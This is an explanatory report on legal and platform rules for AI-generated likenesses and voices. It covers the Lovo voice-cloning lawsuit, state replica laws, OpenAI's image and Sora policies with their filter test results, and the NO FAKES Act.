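Most of these claimants were famous, but Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were working voice actors in New York. People heard them in advertisements, television and games, usually without knowing their names. In 2019 and 2020 anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr paid Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200 for recordings, which the buyers promised to use only for internal tests or academic research. The actors say both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated speech. In 2023 they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo had been offering his cloned voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

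Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. In July 2025 Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, assumed the facts in the complaint to be true, as judges must at that stage, and went through the claims:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | It covers any living person's voice, including a digital clone |
| State consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo sold subscribers "commercial rights" it did not have |
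| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| Copyright: Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo used part of it to promote its product |
| Copyright: training the model | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover new sounds that imitate it |
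| Lanham Act: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the product, rather than a sign of who made it |
| Lanham Act: false advertising | Dismissed | A false claim to hold a licence does not describe the product's qualities |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no loss that fraud law compensates |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law replaces such claims in New York |

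Lovo had argued that the actors were not celebrities. Oetken answered that the Lanham Act requires only enough recognition to confuse consumers. The actors lost this claim instead because clients paid them for the sound of their voices, so the voices functioned mainly as a service, and would have even if the actors were famous. Babe Ruth's daughters lost a similar case over a baseball calendar because the photographs of Ruth were the calendar's contents and did not indicate who had published it.

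The opinion also gives a practical reason for caution, similar to Kozinski's. If a voice were a trademark, Lehrman could sue a newcomer who happened to sound like him. Trademark rights can also be transferred. Oetken cites a case in which Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to a society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

The Civil Rights Law has a simpler test. The plaintiff must show that somebody used their voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent. The voice must be recognisable, but recognition by colleagues was enough at this stage, and using invented names did not protect Lovo. The company argued that because New York's 2021 statute mentions digital replicas only of the dead, the living have no such protection. Oetken disagreed, because the state's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated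 figure could count as a living person's "portrait".

Two smaller points in the ruling could matter a lot to AI companies. Claims under this law expire after one year, but Lovo's software kept producing new recordings, and each might start a new one-year period. Lovo's customers could also be liable for using the clones commercially, whatever Lovo had promised them.

The ruling is less useful against a general-purpose image generator. Lovo chose two people, sold their voices as named products and used them in its own promotion. A company whose model draws an actor only when a user asks can argue that the user, if anyone, used the actor's face commercially. The actor could answer that the ability to draw celebrities attracts subscribers. Oetken had no reason to decide between these arguments.

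No court has decided whether Lovo broke the law. The actors amended their complaint in July 2025, and Lovo again challenged the training claim, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a case file on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo then filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to the *Lehrman v Lovo Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the case the next day, before a hearing planned for June. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company listed assets of only $245,224. Even if the actors win, there may be little left to collect, especially if other voice actors join them.

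Google, a richer defendant, faces a similar claim in California. David Greene, a former host at the US broadcaster NPR, sued in January 2026 over a voice in Google's NotebookLM, which can generate podcast-style conversations. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), relies on the publicity statute and the common law. According to the *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026), he alleges that Google trained on his broadcasts and that the voice misled ordinary listeners "regardless of the precise technical means used". The second allegation follows *Midler*. If Greene's voice is well known and Google deliberately imitated it for profit, he may not need to prove that his recordings were in the training data.

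In July a federal judge sent the case back to state court, agreeing with Greene that it concerned his likeness rather than the copying of copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Remands To State Court Journalist’s Claim Google Copied Voice*, 2026). In October the state judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint stated no valid claim (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Greene still has to prove that the voice is his. Book narrators and others have brought related suits against Google and Meta, and by August both companies had asked federal judges to dismiss them (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

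### Do the replica laws require fame?

Several states have passed laws on digital replicas since 2020, and Congress has been considering a federal one, the NO FAKES Act. In the three states with the best-known laws, a living person generally does not need to be famous, while for the dead the answer varies:

| Law | Who is covered | Fame or commercial value needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (2024) | Any individual, living or dead | No |
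| California, publicity statute | Any living person | No |
| California, contract law on replicas (2024) | Anyone who agrees to provide personal or professional services | No |
| California, replicas of the dead (2024) | People whose identity had value at death or because of it | Yes |
| New York, Civil Rights Law | Any living person | No |
| New York, replicas of dead performers (2021) | New Yorkers who regularly acted, sang, danced or played music for a living | No, but they must have been professionals |

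The California contract law voids some agreements that would let an employer replace a person's work with a replica. It applies when the contract does not describe the replica's uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. The law would help a voice actor like Lehrman more than a film star, who has an agent to read the contract.

Tennessee's law is the most useful to a private person. It defines "voice" to include a simulation, which closes the gap that *Midler* left in California's statute. It can also apply to somebody who knowingly publishes an unauthorised voice or likeness without selling anything, although it exempts news, commentary and satire to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The neighbour might therefore have a claim there over a drunk-driving picture posted as a joke. The act also covers suppliers of tools whose primary purpose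 is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission, but probably not the developer of a general image model, which has many other purposes. Record companies lobbied for the act, and it lets them sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them.

California's right of publicity does not require fame, but it can still be worth more to the famous. Under the state's publicity statute, a living plaintiff who wins receives at least $750. Anything more depends on the plaintiff's loss or the defendant's profits, which may be close to nothing if the plaintiff is unknown. The losing side also pays the winner's legal fees, so an unknown person who sues a company and loses could owe far more than $750. For an unauthorised replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording, the state's minimum is $10,000.

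## OpenAI's image generator: from blocking public figures to an opt-out list

State replica laws mostly help people who find out about a picture and can afford to sue over it. A developer can act earlier by deciding whom its model will draw. In 2023, OpenAI tried to block all still images of public figures. In 2025, it began to allow images of adult public figures unless they objected.

### Blocking everyone

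OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company first blocked images of public figures. Before the release, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from early users and found public figures in about 3,500 images. Some of the prompts behind those images named no one, since a request for "a famous pop-star" could produce a real one. OpenAI was worried about misinformation and about depicting people without their consent, so it extended its blocklist of names and added a classifier to detect public figures in generated images.

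ChatGPT also rewrote prompts, replacing public figures' names and branded objects with generic descriptions. It changed Kim Jong-un to "a political leader" in a prompt about playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, and LeBron James to "a professional basketball player" in one about riding in the Kentucky Derby. This rewriting may explain DALL-E 3's low occurrence rate in the Sony test, although the researchers may not have used the model through ChatGPT.

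OpenAI tested the block on 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to request public figures, and none of the resulting images contained one. It then tried 500 prompts from early users that had tended to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these, and the image system refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced an image of a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

The block worked, but it applied regardless of what the picture showed, so it protected Kim from a ukulele joke just as it protected an actress from a fake arrest photograph.

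### Jang's case for an opt-out

OpenAI dropped its general block on images of public figures in March 2025, when it released the image generator built into GPT-4o. For adult public figures, the new rules instead restricted specific content, including violence, hateful imagery, erotic content and instructions for illicit activities. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18. The software developer Simon Willison called the policy "much more permissive" than DALL-E's (Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*), while the technology site BGR objected that OpenAI was making deepfakes too easy.

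Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create, because they can easily imagine the worst use of a picture but tend to undervalue everyday jokes and cannot foresee many of the good uses. Jang wanted the policy on public figures to treat everyone equally. OpenAI would offer an opt-out to anyone its models could depict, and would not judge who was "important enough" to protect.

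The argument about importance is a fair objection to a blocklist, because somebody has to decide whether a town councillor belongs on it, but it doesn't favour opt-out over opt-in. OpenAI could have refused to draw any real person without their agreement, which also requires no judgement about fame. Its video app later blocked public figures who had not consented.

A better reason for an opt-out is the value of satire and political speech, since few politicians would agree in advance to be mocked. But politicians can opt out too, and OpenAI's description of the list includes no exception for satire, so the rule protects satire of them only until they object.

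### Who can use the list

People have to know about the list to use it. OpenAI announced it in an addendum to a system card, and Jang explained it in a personal newsletter. Willison, who reads such documents closely, said the most interesting details were "tucked away" there. OpenAI also linked to the form in its July 2025 guidance on images and videos, but that guidance gives tips to people who make pictures. Someone who has never used ChatGPT has little reason to read any of these.

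It is also unclear who can opt out. Jang's post offers the opt-out to anyone the models can depict, but the addendum and the guidance offer it to "public figures". The difference matters to a person who was briefly in the news, or to a teacher with many photographs online. A commenter on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. If OpenAI checks whether applicants are public figures, its staff are again deciding who is important enough to opt out.

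Performers have talent agencies that could presumably fill in the opt-out form for still images for them, as some did for Sora. TheWrap also advised performers to go to the studios, which were already flagging content to OpenAI, though largely to protect their own intellectual property.

ChatGPT may still refuse to draw someone who has not opted out. Some of the people it declined to show in the Tow Center's test may have opted out, or a filter may have reacted to the protest setting. In August 2026, tong-118 posted *Feature Request* on OpenAI's developer forum, asking for an exception for traditional fine art because it seemed less likely to deceive than photorealistic pictures. Someone replied that they would log the idea as a feature request. One post is weak evidence, but it suggests that the filters still block some of the artistic uses that the 2025 policy was meant to allow.

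Google Cloud's celebrity filter gives the depicted person no comparable role, because Google decides who counts as a celebrity and which customers may bypass the filter. Other Google products can be more permissive, as NewsGuard found with Nano Banana Pro.

### People in uploaded photographs

As written, OpenAI's policy gave private individuals a stronger right than public figures. Public figures had to opt out of being depicted, whereas users needed a private individual's consent before editing a photograph of that person.

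In practice, the rule protecting the star is easier to enforce, because the system can at least block her name. When Willison uploaded a selfie and asked ChatGPT to add a bear, the result was clearly him. He had every right to ask for this, but someone with a stolen selfie could have made the same request.

Adding the neighbour's name to the opt-out list would not help, because a user can upload her photograph without typing her name. To block the photograph, OpenAI would have to store her face and compare it with the faces in other people's uploads, including the faces of bystanders who had never asked for protection. That would be a large facial recognition system, and many private people would probably dislike it more than the risk of a fake picture. OpenAI itself forbids customers from using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

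When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it protected children regardless of who they were by blocking all edits to photorealistic images of them. A classifier labelled each upload as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the realistic children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs.

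This approach works for private people because the filter only has to estimate an age. A filter could protect adults similarly by refusing to put any real person in an uploaded image into a humiliating scene. It would make mistakes with jokes among friends, but the neighbour would not need to know the product existed to be protected.

### Living artists

OpenAI protects living artists without asking them to fill in a form. In 2023 it began refusing requests for pictures in a living artist's style and started a blocklist of names, citing concerns in the creative community. It kept the refusal for the GPT-4o generator. Someone at OpenAI has to decide which names go on such a list, the kind of judgement Jang wanted to avoid for public figures.

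Legal rights do not explain the difference well. US copyright protects particular works rather than a general style, so an illustrator usually cannot sue over an imitation that copies no specific picture. The film star has a legal claim over some commercial uses of her face, yet she has to object. Competition may be a better explanation, because a still image can replace a commission for the illustrator whose style it imitates but seldom replaces an actor's performance.

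The rule also covers only individuals, and users could still request studio styles. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying that its policies prevented images that "directly mimic any living artists' work". The article points out that Hayao Miyazaki, the animation director and Studio Ghibli co-founder, is alive. A user who could not request Miyazaki's style by name could presumably ask for the studio's and get much the same picture.

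The protection ends when an artist dies, even though an estate may own the copyright in the paintings for decades afterwards. This makes some sense as a way to protect working artists' income, but less as a way to respect what an artist would have wanted.

### Test results in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives only overall results. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI published on 8 September, divides them into nine categories and includes the April model for comparison. Each of OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts ended in a harmless image, a block or a forbidden image that reached the user. The first three columns of figures below are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models:

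| Category | Harmless image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown | Forbidden image shown, April model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
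| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| Overall | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. Some categories are also small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the apparent improvement is one image.

The low violation rates depend on what OpenAI forbids. Only 0.35% of the political prompts produced an image that OpenAI forbids, yet a month later the new generator illustrated most of the false election claims that NewsGuard tested. The prompts differed, and OpenAI's grader may not have counted many of NewsGuard's images as violations.

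The "Other" row is the most relevant to the people depicted. OpenAI says it covers religious figures, religious satire, fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, attempts to bypass safeguards, and image-based requests. The second new model, Flare, showed a forbidden image for 1.53% of these prompts. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 900 prompts, which would make this the largest of the nine categories. Readers cannot tell from the combined rate whether the filters block a fake picture of a private person as reliably as a cartoon of a prophet.

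Testing for compromising depictions at all is a step forward for OpenAI. Its 2025 list of restricted content for public figures named violence, hate, erotica and illicit activities, followed by "other areas", but did not mention humiliation. A picture of the film star drunk at the wheel fits the new wording much better than it fit that list.

Religious figures are an odd addition. Under US law, nobody can sue because a picture insults a prophet or a god, and a figure who died centuries ago has no estate that could submit OpenAI's form. Believers do have an interest, since they may find the picture deeply offensive. OpenAI may also fear violence. In 2015, gunmen killed twelve people in an attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which had published cartoons of Muhammad. But religious institutions hold power, and satire is one of the main ways to criticise them. By listing religious satire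 as something to guard against, OpenAI contradicts its 2025 defence of satirical speech. It also seems to go against Jang's advice to separate staff members' discomfort from real harm.

The figures do not show that OpenAI blocks all such pictures. Nearly three quarters of the "Other" prompts ended in a harmless image, and some of those may have shown religious figures respectfully.

Neither 2026 card has a row for brands or fictional characters. OpenAI may well filter both, since it said in 2023 that it changed or refused some prompts to reduce copyright and trademark problems. But without published rates, nobody outside the company can compare how well its current filters protect a studio's character with how well they protect a private person.

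### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 forbid using a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule covers everyone, famous or not, and applies to voices as well as photorealistic images. A realistic picture of a neighbour driving drunk would probably break it. An obvious cartoon of the same scene would not, even if it was cruel, so the neighbour would have to rely on the separate bans on harassment and defamation.

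Neither these policies nor the two 2026 system cards mention the opt-out list. The guidance that links to the form dates from July 2025, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still handles requests the same way.

The rules for the models themselves seem more stable. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should default to inaction when two rules that users cannot override conflict, such as those on creators' rights and privacy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities.

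The 2025 Model Spec also lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as one of the company's three goals. That goal favours people who can threaten a lawsuit or attract journalists.

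## Sora 2: separate rules for the living, the dead and fictional characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It generated realistic video clips of up to ten seconds, with sound, which users shared in a TikTok-like app. At launch, living people could appear in a video only if they had agreed, whereas six months earlier OpenAI had begun to allow still images of public figures unless they objected. Fictional characters could appear unless their owners objected, and OpenAI published no rule for the dead.

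### The rules at launch

New users filmed themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking, as The Public's Radio describes. OpenAI called the resulting likeness a "cameo". Users decided who could use their cameo and could withdraw permission later. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could also see and delete every video their cameo appeared in, including other users' unpublished drafts.

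OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a ban on generating public figures from text and a block on generating any other real person without a cameo. The app also rejected uploaded images if it detected a face, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Sora's Controls Don't Block All Deepfakes or Copyright Infringements*. That protected the neighbour much better than ChatGPT's rules did, because a user who had her photograph could not turn it into a video, and the neighbour did not need to know that Sora existed. But it also prevented users from animating harmless family snapshots.

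OpenAI required copyright holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters used in Sora. Babu (2025), in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had begun telling studios and talent agencies about the opt-out process in the week before the launch. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos* as saying, "Our general approach has been to treat likeness and copyright distinctly."

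There is a reasonable argument for treating real people and fictional characters differently. A fake video can humiliate a person, while an unauthorised cartoon mostly costs a company money, which it can try to recover later. But OpenAI also made it laborious for owners to object. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) reports that they could not exclude a whole catalogue and had to ask OpenAI to block specific characters or flag particular videos. An independent cartoonist with one character would have had less to list than a studio, but would probably have learned about the objection form from the news.

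OpenAI's usage rules banned using another person's likeness without their permission. The dead cannot give permission, but Sora still allowed videos of historical figures, a company spokesperson confirmed to PCMag, according to Android Authority. Users soon made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X.

OpenAI's published safety tests covered sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion, and extremism and hate. Its filters caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of the forbidden videos in each category. The company gave no figures for videos that showed someone without consent or copied a character, the two main complaints over the following weeks.

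### What the studios and actors obtained

OpenAI announced changes for all three groups within three weeks:

| Depicted party | Rule on 30 September | Rule by 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Living person | Blocked without consent | Blocked without consent, with stronger filters |
| Fictional character | Available until the owner objected | Owner promised more control, including a full ban |
| Dead public figure | Available | Available until the estate objected |

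OpenAI addressed fictional characters first. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reports that users had made SpongeBob SquarePants give a speech as a dictator and put Ronald McDonald into the dating show *Love Is Blind*. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". Owners could set conditions or forbid all use, and OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed their characters to appear.

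The Public's Radio described this as a switch to opt-in, but Altman did not say in his post that a character would be unavailable until its owner agreed. An owner who never contacted OpenAI may have been no better off than before.

Altman later said that the company had changed course after speaking to stakeholders, and that video had "felt more different to images than people expected", as *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* reports. The powerful stakeholders included three rival talent agencies, WME, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, which opted out all their clients. On 6 October the head of the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, joined the public criticism, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*.

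Agencies should not have needed to opt actors out of a product that was supposed to require them to opt in. Those that did either misunderstood the rule or did not trust it. OpenAI is partly to blame for the confusion. According to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, agencies complained that OpenAI had told some rights holders they would need to opt out and others the opposite.

The rule failed to protect Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Users could generate his face and voice in Sora even though he had not agreed to appear. He complained to his union, and on 20 October SAG-AFTRA (2025), which represents American screen performers, published a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI and the agencies. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its filters, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. All the signatories endorsed the NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on digital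 replicas.

The statement calls the Cranston videos "unintentional" but does not explain how they got past the filters. OpenAI's rules for actors and characters may have conflicted. The chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad* has Cranston's face, so a product that lets users generate the character will probably generate the actor too. George Wendt's lawsuit over the *Cheers* robots raised much the same problem in the 1990s. A filter could solve it by blocking every live-action character whose actor has not consented, but then the actor's refusal would override the studio's permission.

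According to the statement, "all artists, performers, and individuals" have the right to decide whether Sora can simulate them. Cranston could enforce that right through a union and an agency that already had OpenAI's attention, whereas someone outside the entertainment industry could use the app's report button.

### Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr.

Cranston only needed OpenAI to enforce its existing rule, but the families of the dead needed a new one. On 7 October Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of him, writing that it was "NOT what he'd want". Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that the comedian George Carlin's daughter was getting daily emails about videos of her father, which she found "overwhelming, and depressing".

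OpenAI announced its first concession the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*. Authorised representatives or estate owners could now ask OpenAI not to use the likeness of a "recently deceased" public figure.

Bernice King, Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, publicly agreed with Williams. Sora users had made videos of her father stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. Another showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to a Washington Post report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. On 16 October OpenAI announced that it had paused all videos of King at his estate's request.

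No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* reproduces the joint statement by OpenAI and the estate, which acknowledges "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concludes that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likenesses. If families have ultimate control, their objections override those free speech interests.

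Bernice King rejected the free speech argument, writing that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, also reports her point that her father was never an elected official. Her argument is legally weak, since the First Amendment protects foolish speech. But the First Amendment restricts the government rather than private companies, as *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* notes, so OpenAI was free to refuse the videos for any reason.

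Blocking King was also an odd remedy for racist videos, because it stopped respectful videos of him along with abusive ones and left other historical figures available. A filter that reliably stopped racist abuse would have protected every Black historical figure and still let a teacher make a respectful video about King. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, had also complained, and one of the videos showed her father wrestling with King. By November OpenAI had also cracked down on videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television host Fred Rogers, again only after an outcry, according to Fortune (2025).

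### Who can object for a dead person

OpenAI did not tell Axios what "recently deceased" meant. Robin Williams died in 2014 and George Carlin in 2008, and either death might count as recent. King died in 1968, which is not recent in any ordinary sense. The King statement invited requests from estates without using the word "recently", but in December a spokesperson was still limiting the offer to the recently deceased, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle*. So either King's estate received an exception or OpenAI did not apply the limit strictly.

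The offer also covered only the use of a likeness in "Sora cameos", which were recordings that living users made of themselves, and nobody had made one of King. OpenAI evidently meant to cover ordinary videos too, since it blocked them, but it seems to have written the rule in a hurry.

The "authorised representative" who controls an estate may not be the person whom a video hurts. Marilyn Monroe, for example, left most of her estate to her acting teacher. Zelda Williams objected as a daughter, but OpenAI's rule gave the decision to whoever represented or owned her father's estate. If a dead actor's son finds the videos unbearable but the executor wants to license them, the son has no say. Axios' Megan Morrone suggested that OpenAI was showing families how they might earn money from dead relatives indefinitely, with the company taking a cut.

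OpenAI's rule did improve on the law in one way, because it applied regardless of where the person had lived or whether a post-mortem right existed. Princess Diana's estate had no such right under British law, but it could have made a request to OpenAI if the company counted a death in 1997 as recent.

Some dead people have nobody to make a request on their behalf. That seems acceptable for Abraham Lincoln, whose last undisputed descendant died in 1985, because nobody alive is grieving for him and historians can correct a false video. It is harder to justify for a minor television actor who died last year without close relatives or a managed estate. The actor's friends may be just as upset as a famous person's children, but OpenAI's rule did not let them make a request.

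The offer did not cover private people who had died. This mattered little at launch, because the model could not have reproduced their faces and the app rejected photographs. But by 23 March 2026, OpenAI was letting users animate photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people shown had consented. A grandson could not honestly declare this for his dead grandmother, although an affectionate video of her seems one of the most likely uses. The change also weakened the neighbour's protection, because a user could falsely declare that the neighbour had consented. OpenAI tried to limit the damage by filtering these videos more strictly than cameos.

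### Opt-out and its costs

Supporters of an opt-out for the dead can argue that an opt-in would keep much of history out of a new medium. A teacher who wanted a short scene of Richard Nixon and his advisers in the Oval Office would need permission from several families, and any adviser without heirs could never be shown. Families might also refuse for bad reasons, such as to suppress ridicule that a dead politician deserved. Biographers in the United States do not generally need a family's approval, but an opt-in would let families block videos.

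The main objection to an opt-out is that it leaves the work of finding and reporting misuse to people who gain nothing from the product. *Forgiveness Before Permission* argues that OpenAI made individuals and estates search the internet for misuse and request its removal, when the company could have prevented it. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya calls this a "significant burden on families", who may already be in distress, and adds that by the time they request removal, the videos have spread to other platforms. The developer has less reason to act quickly, because there could be "little legal downside" to waiting for a complaint, as Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR.

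Satire needs the opt-out less than its defenders suggest, because a cartoonist can draw Nixon and an actor can play him without fooling anyone. Realistic video is more valuable for teaching history, but it is also more likely to mislead viewers who see the clip without the lesson. These benefits probably justify an opt-out for people who died long ago, but not for people whose children are being emailed the clips. A better rule would require the estate's permission for a fixed period, perhaps the 20 years that Virginia's post-mortem right lasts, and allow respectful or critical depictions after that. For recently dead people without an estate, the safest rule would be to refuse.

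OpenAI's defence of free speech also fits badly with its rule for the living. Sora let users mock Kennedy but not a serving president who had declined to make a cameo, although satire matters more when its target still holds power. The rule still allows jokes about people who enjoy them. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let users put him into videos, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes one in which police confront him over a fake hit-and-run.

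### The Disney licence

In December 2025 the Walt Disney Company announced a three-year licence allowing Sora's users to generate more than 200 animated, masked and creature characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*, along with their costumes, props and vehicles. ChatGPT's image generator would be able to use them too. Disney planned to show selected fan videos on its streaming service, invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the warrants took the place of a cash licensing fee.

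A deal like this gives a studio a commercial reason to want good filters, because a licence to generate Mickey Mouse is worth very little if anybody can do it for free. The neighbour, by contrast, wants OpenAI to refuse the drunk-driving video, and no share of the revenue would make it acceptable.

The licence excluded all actors' likenesses and voices. Users could have put Darth Vader in a video, but not with James Earl Jones's voice. For Han Solo and Leia, whom actors had played on screen, the licence covered animated or illustrated versions. Disney may not have had the right to license the actors' faces, and the exclusion would have avoided the conflict that may have caused Cranston's problem.

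OpenAI also promised Disney "age-appropriate policies" and controls against harmful content. The announcement does not specify whether fans could have made fun of the characters. OpenAI would presumably have blocked a video of Mickey driving drunk, even if its maker meant it as criticism of Disney.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reports that Disney and OpenAI had still not finalised their agreement and that they wound down the partnership. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that Disney said it would keep looking for ways to work with AI platforms. Sora was unavailable by 26 April.

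Complaints about likenesses do not seem to have caused the closure, although the consumer group Public Citizen had demanded in November that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. Bloomberg reports that the company was trying to simplify its range of products. OpenAI had published its new safety rules for Sora only the day before it announced the closure.

The closure did not erase the clips that had already spread to other sites. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had warned in December that limits on one platform would not apply to others. An estate that opted out of Sora would have to make a separate request to every other company whose video generator can produce the same face.

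## The NO FAKES Act: a proposed federal right against digital replicas

A federal law could spare performers and estates from negotiating with each developer separately. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give every person, famous or not, a right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. But the right would mostly apply after someone has published a copy, and it would seldom require a developer to refuse a request.

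### Status in December 2026

The bill has had several versions since 2023, and a law firm's guide, Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), counts the one introduced in May 2026 as the fourth. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved that version by voice vote on 18 June. *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (Manfredi, 2026) describes the vote as unanimous, but voice votes do not record individual positions. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

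One of the four, Ted Cruz, later blocked the bill. On 30 September its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can prevent, and Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). A broader deal had also failed. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the White House was offering to support NO FAKES and other online safety bills if Congress also blocked state AI laws.

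The bill had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What counts as a replica

The committee text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The definition covers works in which the person did not actually perform or appear, as well as real performances or appearances whose "fundamental character" someone has changed. A realistic picture of a neighbour driving drunk, made from a snapshot of her, would probably qualify.

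A cartoon of the same scene would not qualify as a digital replica, however cruel. Neither would Samsung's robot in a wig, nor the backing singer who imitated Bette Midler, because a human impersonator is not computer-generated. The bill therefore protects less than *White* does, but it forbids more uses of what it protects. It would cover anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public, even as a joke and for no money.

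Making a replica and keeping it private would remain legal under the bill. The bill is less clear about sending the drunk-driving picture only to the neighbour's employer. It lists "distribution" and "transmission", but the clause as a whole seems to be about publication.

Fame matters in only one provision of the bill, a limit on liability that the committee added for replicas whose resemblance to a real person is "purely coincidental". The limit applies if that person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. Such a rule is necessary because an image model that invents a face will sometimes produce one that looks like a real person. It would not excuse a user who uploaded a neighbour's photograph, since that resemblance is deliberate.

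### Licences and death

Living people could license the right to their digital replicas but not sell it outright, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A licence could last at most ten years and would need a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The May version let an adult's representative sign, but the committee's version requires the adult's own signature. A child's licence could last at most five years, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turned 18. Union agreements that cover replicas could set different terms.

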